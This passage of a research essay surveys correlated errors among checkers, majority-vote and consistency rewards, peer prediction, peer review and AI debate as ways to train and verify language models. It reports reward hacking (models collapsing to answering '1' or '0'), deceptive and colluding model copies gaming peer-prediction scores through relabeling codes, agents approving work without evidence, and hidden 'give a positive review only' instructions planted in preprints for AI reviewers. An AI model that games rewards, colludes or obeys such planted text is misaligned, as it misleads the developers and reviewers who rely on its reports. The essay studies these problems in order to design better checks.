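The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) also summarizes two SCORE tests that reused the original data. In the first, researchers reran the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74 percent. In the second, which covered a separate set of 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper chose their own methods to answer the original question. They reached the original conclusion 74 percent of the time, but only 34 percent of their analyses found an effect of nearly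 the same size. Success on one of SCORE's tests was only weakly related to success on the others, so a paper that passes a rerun may well fail with new data.

Researchers disagree about what a failed replication means. The second study may have missed a real effect by chance, or changed something that mattered. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of the stimulus produce the effect. Tyner and colleagues also selected only positive results, some of which were larger by chance, so somewhat smaller effects were to be expected in the replications. The overall replication rate also depends on the definition of success. Thirteen definitions gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, and the highest came from pooling the new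 data with the original data, which is not an independent test.

Researchers also disagree about whether there is a crisis. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes Fanelli's argument that a healthy field should not expect every study to replicate, and Shiffrin and colleagues' argument that something close to the present failure rate may be necessary for progress. Others answer that later researchers waste years building on false results. Both sides can accept that a single failure to replicate doesn't refute a claim. But when well-designed replications find a median effect less than half as large as the published one, readers who accepted the published numbers were too confident.

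### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three checkers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when all three are wrong (0.2³ = 0.008) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096). The total is 10.4 percent, about half the error rate of one checker. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time, so the second and third checkers don't reduce the error rate.

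Most real checkers fall between these extremes. Suppose the checkers rely on the same textbook in half of all cases and so give the same verdict, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. In the other half they err independently, and the majority is wrong 10.4 percent of the time. Overall, the majority is wrong in 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10.4 = 15.2 percent of cases.

| Number of checkers | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, common cause in half of cases | Wrong majority, identical errors |
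|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 20% |
| Very many | near 0% | near 10% | 20% |

If checkers' errors have a common cause in half of the cases, adding more checkers cannot bring the error rate below 10 percent. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. A unanimous verdict from three checkers is wrong 1.5 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but 13.7 percent of the time when half of the cases have a common cause.

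### Rewarding the majority answer

Some developers train models on this kind of vote. The model answers a question perhaps sixteen times, a program finds the most common final answer, and every attempt that gave this answer receives a reward. This method needs no answer key. One version is called test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions it has to answer.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates two ways the vote can go wrong. An unlucky sample may produce a majority for an answer that the model doesn't usually give, and taking more samples fixes that. But if the model's usual answer is wrong, more samples make a wrong majority more likely. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 60 percent of attempts, for example, the majority of 15 attempts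 is wrong 79 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

Majority reward often works well, although on this account it should teach a model nothing it did not already know. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment in which majority reward raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. They explain that training combines the adjustments from hundreds of questions before it changes the model, so a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in how the model answers that question. Correct labels prevail because they push the model in a common direction, while wrong labels that push it in unrelated directions mostly cancel out.

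They tested this by corrupting correct labels. When they reversed the reward for a random 20 percent of answers, the expected direction of training did not change. They then reversed the same share by a rule that counted the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The cosine between the corrupted direction and the correct one, which is 1 when the two are the same, fell to 0.29. With 31 percent reversed by the rule, it was −0.13, so training pointed away from the right answers. Random measurement error in a reward does little harm, even when it is frequent, but error that follows a pattern does much more.

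Wilson and colleagues also trained a model twice on the same questions, once with majority reward and once with the true answers. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with majority reward and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of its most common answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7 percent to only 77.2 percent with majority reward, and to 84.5 percent with true answers. So majority reward mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt an answer that it could already have reached by voting. These runs lasted only twenty steps and used a model from the Qwen family, which can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness.

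In other runs, models have settled on a single answer regardless of the problem. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model trained with majority reward came to answer "1" to almost every mathematics problem. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that settled on "0". Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because the model had found the right answer and learned to report a different one.

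*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how the collapse reinforces itself. Once a wrong answer wins the vote, the reward makes that answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. False majorities are also much more common on hard questions, where developers are least likely to have an answer key.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving no positive reward unless one answer has a clear lead. The usual algorithm gives extra weight to successes that are rare within a group of attempts, so without this rule a few lucky guesses could steer the training. The rule cannot help when the model is confidently wrong. A model that learned only the old advice about aspirin would say "yes, start" nearly every time, and this vote would look as reliable as a unanimous vote for the correct answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond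 Human Supervision* (2026) finds the same limit in several newer safeguards, because they all still take the reward from the model's own answers.

### Rewarding consistency

Developers can also ask one question in several wordings and reward the model for giving the same answer each time. This is useful because a contradiction proves an error even when nobody knows the truth. If a model agrees that Peru is larger than Chile and, when asked separately, that Chile is larger than Peru, one of its answers must be wrong.

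Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use such pairs to set a lower bound on the number of errors that two models share. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, and these contradictions reveal six shared errors without an answer key. In the other four, both reject the true statement, which without an answer key looks the same as both being right. In the model outputs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, contradictions revealed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

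This makes contradiction a useful sign of error, but a developer who rewards consistency may remove the contradictions and leave the errors. Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes, which read a model's internal activity, on both statements of each pair. These probes often classified the true statement as false and the false one as true, which is wrong but not contradictory. The experiment did not train a language model to be consistent, but the same incentive would apply, because a model can earn the full reward by being wrong in the same way every time.

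Consistency rewards are easier to justify as training for honesty than as a check on accuracy. If a model tells a man who hates pills that he doesn't need aspirin, but tells everyone else to start taking it, the listener's wishes have changed its answer. Rewarding the model for giving the same answer in both conversations would discourage that, but it wouldn't show whether the answer was right.

### Asking models from different developers

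Competing companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, and recent measurements suggest that the models are far from independent. A panel of these models may therefore miss many of the errors that one model's samples share, even though in science a rival laboratory is a better check than a colleague down the hall.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, because test-writers try to make some wrong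 options tempting, and people answering independently would also fall for them. But tempting options still cause shared errors, which voting does not remove. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote failed to select a correct answer that at least one model had given.

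Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of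 the judges' "errors" are debatable.

Questions about future events avoid that difficulty, because the outcome shows which answers were right. On such questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These studies mostly tested models that have since been replaced, but in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) examined 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), and voting cannot pick a correct answer that no model gave. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent, so a developer who has measured every pair can still underestimate how often all the models fail together. An error in the answer key would also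 look like a universal failure, and with only 17 cases, a few such errors would matter.

Choosing models from different families does lower the correlation, but that may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues give the exact relation. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

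When both error rates are 20 percent, reducing the correlation between errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared error rate from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15 percent lowers the shared error rate to 6.8 percent. In measurements on fifteen open models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A developer may therefore gain more from a more accurate checker than from a less similar one. Diversity still has some value, since Chen found that a varied panel beat repeated samples from one model when the answers were of equal quality.

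### Where independence can come from

Törnberg recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and model families and recording each reviewer's judgment before it sees the others'. Recording judgments first is easy and prevents reviewers from copying one another, but it doesn't address mistakes they all learned in training. Sources that weren't trained on the same text are better checks on those mistakes.

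Rerunning a program is such a check, as is taking a new measurement or asking someone who knows the facts at first hand. In SCORE, reruns gave approximately the original result for 91 percent of papers that shared data and code, but for only 38 percent of those whose data the researchers had to reconstruct from public sources. Developers can require a model to submit its data and code along with its conclusion, and reward only conclusions that a rerun reproduces. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a similar check to majority reward, giving more weight to attempts whose work an outside tool confirms. Neither method catches a bad choice of analysis, because a program that averages the wrong column will produce the same wrong average every time.

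When no tool can test a claim, developers have to use a sample of questions with known answers to measure how often their checkers fail together. Gorbett and colleagues tried to avoid some of that work by training a detector to identify shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one case where the models agreed on a correct answer, the detector ranked the error as more suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only about 65 percent of the time on new ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

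Repeating a procedure is therefore worthwhile in training, because it takes little compute and removes chance errors. Majority reward is a reasonable way to make a model more dependable on questions it usually gets right, provided someone audits the answers and stops the run when reward stops tracking accuracy. It is a bad way to train a model on questions subject to popular misconceptions or on problems at the edge of its ability. Independent checkers are much scarcer than copies of a model, so a developer who pays for nine judges should find out how many independent votes they amount to before using them to set the reward.

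## Scoring answers by comparison with other models' answers

Like majority reward, peer prediction needs no answer key, but it rewards a model for how much its answer helps predict another model's answer. The reasoning is that independent observers can check each other. If two people watch the same street from different windows, each person's honest report helps predict the other's, while an invented report does not. Economists developed the method for human reviewers in the early 2000s, and AI researchers have recently adapted it to language models.

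### Paying people for honest reviews

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) looks for a way to pay people for honest reviews of things like films and online sellers, where there is often no objective outcome to check a review against. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other would not work, because a customer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next customer to have a good one, so she would earn more by hiding what happened.

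In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers like a good product 85 percent of the time and a bad one 45 percent of the time. A customer who dislikes the product will conclude that it is probably bad, but there is still a 54 percent chance that the next customer will like it. If she is paid for agreeing with the next customer, she should say that she liked it.

Miller and colleagues turn her review into a forecast instead. If she reports "disliked", the system forecasts a 54 percent chance that another customer will report "liked". If she reports "liked", the forecast is 71 percent. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other customer then reports. "Disliked" earns her −0.69 on average and "liked" earns −0.75, so she does better by being honest. (The system can add a constant so that nobody ends up owing money.)

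This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. But it isn't the only one. If every customer always reports "liked", each earns −0.34, while honest customers average −0.63. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that reviewers could collude to earn more. Whoever runs their system also has to know in advance how likely each review is for each kind of product.

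### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT removed that last requirement in 2004 with a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer scores well if more people give it than the group predicted. A person's own opinion is some evidence of what others think, so she will usually give a higher estimate of how many people share it than those who disagree with her will. She should therefore expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, and so to score well.

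The method can pick out a correct minority. Suppose a circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it is back where it started? The answer is 4, not the obvious 3, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. (This problem appeared in 1982 on the SAT, the American college admission test, and the person who set it got it wrong.) Say that 30 people in 100 answer 4. They expect most people to miss the extra turn, so they predict that only 20 percent will answer 4, and the other 70 people predict 5 percent. The average prediction is 9.5 percent, so 4 is surprisingly common at 30 percent. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* points out that the method has an advantage over prediction markets because the organizers never have to learn the truth.

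*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method on people by asking whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. Claiming to recognize an invented item greatly lowered a person's score, and people whose pay depended on their scores answered more truthfully.

### A small model as interpreter

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. The models being tested only answer the question, and another model, called the expert, makes the predictions. Qiu and colleagues explain this choice in slides for a conference talk. If each model were rewarded for predicting the others and for being hard to predict, it could earn that reward by answering the question at random and then predicting the others honestly.

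1. Several models answer the same question. The researchers call one of them the source and another the target.
2. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer.
3. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The source's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

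Each model serves in turn as source and target, and if there are several experts, the researchers combine the scores across them. To estimate the probabilities, they show the expert three earlier questions with answers from the same models, then compute how likely the expert would be to write the target's new answer word for word. They then train the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

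Suppose two honest models, the source and the target, each say "yes" half the time and agree on 80 percent of questions. Before the expert sees the source's answer, it gives a 0.5 probability that the target will say "yes". Afterward, if it expects honesty, it gives a 0.8 probability that the target will agree with the source. The source scores ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 if the target agrees and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it doesn't. An honest source therefore averages 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19.

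| What the source does | How often it matches the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 80% | +0.19 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.22 |
| Always says "yes" | 50% | −0.22 |
| Says the opposite of what it believes | 20% | −0.64 |

Subtracting the second logarithm also removes the reward for the customers' trick of always reporting "liked". If both models always say "yes" and the expert knows it, the expert assigns the target's answer a probability of 1 with or without the source, so the score is zero.

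Swapping the answers is harder to prevent. Suppose both models say "no" whenever they believe yes and "yes" whenever they believe no, and the expert has learned this code. The probability that the target says "no" after the source says "no" now equals the earlier probability that it says "yes" after the source says "yes". The other probabilities in the formula carry over in the same way, so both models still average +0.19. The score measures how closely the answers are related, and swapping them doesn't change that.

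Changing the formula alone cannot fully solve this. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a scoring system designed without information about the participants' shared beliefs cannot guarantee that honesty scores strictly higher than every other equilibrium, because the participants can agree to relabel their answers. According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), such a system can at most make honesty score strictly higher than everything except relabeling. The original method of Miller and colleagues does use information about those beliefs, and Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, adjusted it so that honesty scores higher than any other equilibrium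 when there are two possible answers.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first assumes that all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are related, such as how often any two models agree. It is then an equilibrium for the models to answer honestly and the experts to report honest probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives the models higher scores. The proof relies on altered answers containing no more information about what the other models believe than the originals, though some alterations, such as a swap, preserve all of it.

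The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that they all come from the same population and do not differ without limit. If the pool of models and experts is large enough, a model that lies while the others are honest can expect to gain at most a small amount ε. For n models and m experts, "large enough" means

m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

I₀ limits how strongly two answers can be related, L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. In the yes-or-no example, I₀ is 0.92. If one model's probabilities can be up to three times another's, L₀ is 1.10. The formula then requires about 1,300 models and as many experts to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the gain from lying is less than 0.1. A smaller pool might be enough in practice, but the training experiment used four models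 and one expert, so the theorem does not explain the experiment's success.

Despite the paper's title, both theorems are about honesty and not truthfulness. They also consider only a model that lies alone.

### Recovering a model's lost honesty

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine, and used the answer keys only to measure the results. They damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The answers in these pairs came from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters.

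This training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, and it worked better than asking a model to grade each answer directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a small expert, which could not have answered many of the questions itself. But the damaged model had presumably kept most of its knowledge, so the training only had to restore honest reporting. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama. In addition, three of the four copies were honest, so the experiment did not test training on answers from a mostly dishonest group.

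In separate tests, the researchers measured how well scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the model judging it, direct grading did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

Qiu and colleagues explain this with a juror and an informant. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from the informant, so a lie does much less damage to her predictions than to those of a juror who has to rely on the informant. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a better expert can make the method worse. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The models answering had between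 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model did better when it graded answers directly, with a correlation of 0.24.

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that does not explain a negative correlation. A smaller expert is also not always better at spotting deception. In one pairing, an expert with 3 billion parameters gave the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score on only 44 percent of questions. The researchers recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and using whichever works best. This is sensible, but it means that choosing the expert requires an answer key, which the method was supposed to do without.

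They also answer the objection that peer prediction is only a complicated majority vote, in which honest answers win because most of the models are honest. In one test, they used three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and small experts still distinguished the honest models from the deceptive ones. They repeated the test with a model that was never instructed to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training from human feedback, and weaker experts were again effective. Peer prediction can also score long written arguments, which a simple vote cannot, but it takes more computing than direct grading. Scoring the whole set of questions with two 8-billion-parameter models took 20 to 80 GPU-hours, while grading one such model directly took 10 to 30.

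### Collusion

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three scored better. With a much smaller expert, two deceivers scored worse than the honest copies, and the results with three were mixed. Even when deceivers scored better, any one of them would generally have raised its own score by switching to honest answers while the others kept deceiving.

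The last result is encouraging because it suggests that a dishonest group might break up if its members changed one at a time. But if several participants are copies of the policy, each training update changes them all, and they can drift toward a shared code without planning to. The copies in this experiment also coordinated poorly, because they shared only an instruction to give convincing false answers and had no agreed code. A policy trained for a long time against a fixed expert might develop one.

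A developer has the advantage of starting near the honest equilibrium, because a model usually reports what it believes when nothing pushes it to do otherwise. The first copy to swap yes and no on every question would score poorly, and anyone who asked it whether Paris is in France would notice. But a code used only on questions that nobody can check would be much harder to notice.

As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose using a larger and more varied group of models, and they suggest adding human participants. In the slides, the speaker says he is "not satisfied" with this remedy and calls it closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. One reason for doubt is that models from competing companies share errors. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* uses several different models to judge another model's answers, without retraining any of them. It too relies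 on a measure of how closely the judges' reports are related, and that measure also cannot distinguish an honest report from a consistent relabeling.

Later work on collusion based rewards on evidence instead. *PROVE* (2026) studied AI agents that check each other's work and sometimes approve it without the evidence their instructions require. It trained them with rewards from fixed rules applied to the record of what they had done. Fewer than 200 training interactions reduced collusion in new sequences of tasks from 65.0 to 1.0 percent, with no detectable loss of task success. The experiment shows that training can greatly reduce improper approvals when a program can recognize them. It doesn't solve collusion in peer prediction, which is meant for cases where no program can do this.

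### Popular falsehoods

Models can also agree on a falsehood they sincerely believe. Peer prediction handles this better than a majority vote does, but only if some of the other models know the truth too. Suppose that on questions like the one about aspirin, each model gives the outdated advice 90 percent of the time. When one model gives the current advice, a second model also gives it 55 percent of the time, because some corrections appear often in training text. If the expert knows these rates, a source that believes the current advice scores +0.63 on average for giving it and −0.36 for repeating the outdated advice, so it does better by answering honestly even though most models give the outdated advice.

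On a question where all the other models still believe the old advice, the source scores −0.69 for giving the current advice and +0.05 for giving the old advice. If the policy can recognize such questions, training teaches it to repeat the error. The slides describe a related problem. A model that knows it alone has some piece of information gains nothing by revealing it, because the information does not help predict any other model's answer. In science, this would mean giving no credit for a discovery until someone else had also made it.

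The measurements fit this worry. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy and found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. They suspect this is because models' beliefs about each other's answers differ less in scientific and technical subjects. Shared misconceptions might also explain the pattern, since a mistake in a long calculation is likely to be unique to one model, while a false "fact" may come from text that all the models were trained on. No experiment has separated these explanations.

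Peer prediction is therefore better at getting a model to report what it knows than at correcting what it believes. It would be risky as the only reward, and riskiest on questions of general knowledge. A developer could mix in unmarked questions with known answers and withhold the peer reward from a policy that does badly on them. A policy whose code covered those questions would then lose its reward. This would work only while the policy could not tell which questions had an answer key, and it would not correct a falsehood that was also in the key, as happened with the SAT question about circles.

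## Organized skepticism, peer review and the design of AI debate

Majority reward and peer prediction compare answers without requiring anyone to explain what is wrong with an answer. Scientists constantly explain what is wrong with each other's work, and Merton's norm of organized skepticism makes this a duty. A reader who finds a paper unconvincing but doesn't say why leaves the next reader no better informed.

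In December 2010 a team funded by NASA reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow on arsenic instead of phosphorus and build arsenic into its DNA. Within days Rosemary Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, objected on her blog that the team had not purified the DNA well enough to show this. *Science* published eight critical comments and the team's reply in 2011. Redfield also grew the bacterium herself, and in 2012 she and colleagues at Princeton reported that they could detect no arsenic in its purified DNA. *Science* retracted the paper in 2025, over its authors' objections.

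Critics did this work after the paper had passed peer review. They had a reason to do it, because scientists get credit for showing that a famous paper is wrong. The journal gave them a place to publish their objections. Nobody could force the authors to answer, but silence would have looked like an admission that they had no answer.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few experts, usually anonymous and unpaid, and does not publish it until the authors have dealt with their objections. Reviewers can therefore insist on answers, but their motive to find errors is weaker because they seldom suffer for missing one.

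Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two on average, and they did no better when they had to sign their reviews or did not know who wrote the paper. That year William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, planting ten major errors in a report of an invented migraine drug trial. About 200 reviewers caught roughly a third of the errors, and 68 percent missed that the results did not support the conclusions. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues tested 607 reviewers, who found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and training made little difference.

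These counts somewhat understate how many errors reviewers can find, since a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection and stop looking. Several reviewers together also catch more errors than one does, although they tend to miss the same hard ones.

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and one of the largest, now called NeurIPS, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. Random choices at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on roughly 35 percent. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23 percent of 882 papers. These results show that acceptance depends a good deal on who reads the paper. They don't measure how many errors reviewers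 missed, because the committees were also judging novelty and importance, on which competent people differ.

Many peer reviews now come from AI. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews for one major AI conference. AI can also help human reviewers. In a randomized experiment at the ICLR conference in 2025, an AI system sent reviewers private comments on vague or mistaken passages in their reviews, and 27 percent of those who received comments revised their reviews. Finding errors in papers is harder. A 2025 benchmark called SPOT tested models on published papers with errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 percent of these errors, and only about 6 percent of the errors it reported matched a known one. Newer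 models probably do better.

Authors have also learned to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints containing instructions such as "give a positive review only", hidden from human readers in white or tiny type. One author defended the trick as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Manipulation is a greater risk in AI training, because a policy gets millions of tries at the same AI judge, while a scientist has only a few papers and a reputation to lose.

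Ma thinks that better AI reviewers will not solve the problem on their own. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough work to keep out a good deal of bad science. AI has reduced that work much more than the work of checking, and every paper still needs its own check. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, likewise describes peer review as a way of rationing experts' attention, which AI-written submissions can overwhelm. Ma proposes that authors publish a diagram alongside each paper, showing which evidence and assumptions support which claims. A reviewer could then examine one link at a time instead of reconstructing the whole argument from prose. The reviewer would still need to know which link to examine, and an opponent who wants to win has a reason to find the weakest one.

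### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models in a game with these rules:

1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most that was true and useful.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

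Both debaters can be copies of the same model, so that they are evenly matched. After training, users need only the opening answer, because a model trained against a capable critic should rarely give answers it cannot defend.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but decided against it because debaters who shared a reward could tell lies that agree with each other, much like colluders in peer prediction. In a zero-sum game, each debater gains by exposing the other. The method then depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this an empirical question, whose answer may vary with the subject and the judge.

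"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have made the wrong choice. The debaters follow a single line of objections until one of them has no reply, rather than listing everything in favor of each place. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through.

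### A lie about prime numbers

Debaters need a way to find the weak point in a long argument quickly. Irving and colleagues show how with the problem of counting primes. In a small version, Alice and Bob disagree about how many primes there are from 1 to 64. Alice says 19, and Bob correctly says 18. Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob chooses the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

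| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 51, 0 at 52 | 51 |

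The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 51 is not prime, since it equals 3 × 17. Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so wherever Alice puts the extra prime, Bob can pursue a half with a false count. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to find. The method scales well, since a range of about a million numbers takes 20 splits and a range of about a billion takes 30.

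### What optimal play guarantees

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to say how far this can go. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can be sure of winning if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

The judge never has to go through every possible y, because Bob looks for the one that defeats Alice. A judge who has a single adviser and can make only quick checks can settle questions whose answers come with a proof she can check. Adding an opponent and enough rounds lets her settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. Both the memory and the number of rounds may grow only as a fixed power of the question's length. This class of questions,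 called PSPACE, includes counting primes and finding the best move in Go with a limit on turns.

The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that neither debater ever misses the best available statement, which could take unlimited computing power. Even in the small example, Bob has to know the true count for each half. If he had to guess which half was false, he would reach 51 only one time in 64.

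Training may not lead to optimal play either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to spot lies because they get no practice, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They also note that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. A debater can summarize the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but this works neatly only when the parts combine in a simple way, as counts do when added together.

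### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup*, tested debate with people as the debaters. They reasoned that if non-experts cannot get helpful answers from human experts, non-experts will probably also struggle to get them from models that know more than any expert. That year Barnes also described what became known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. This problem had come up in experiments that were not designed to produce it.

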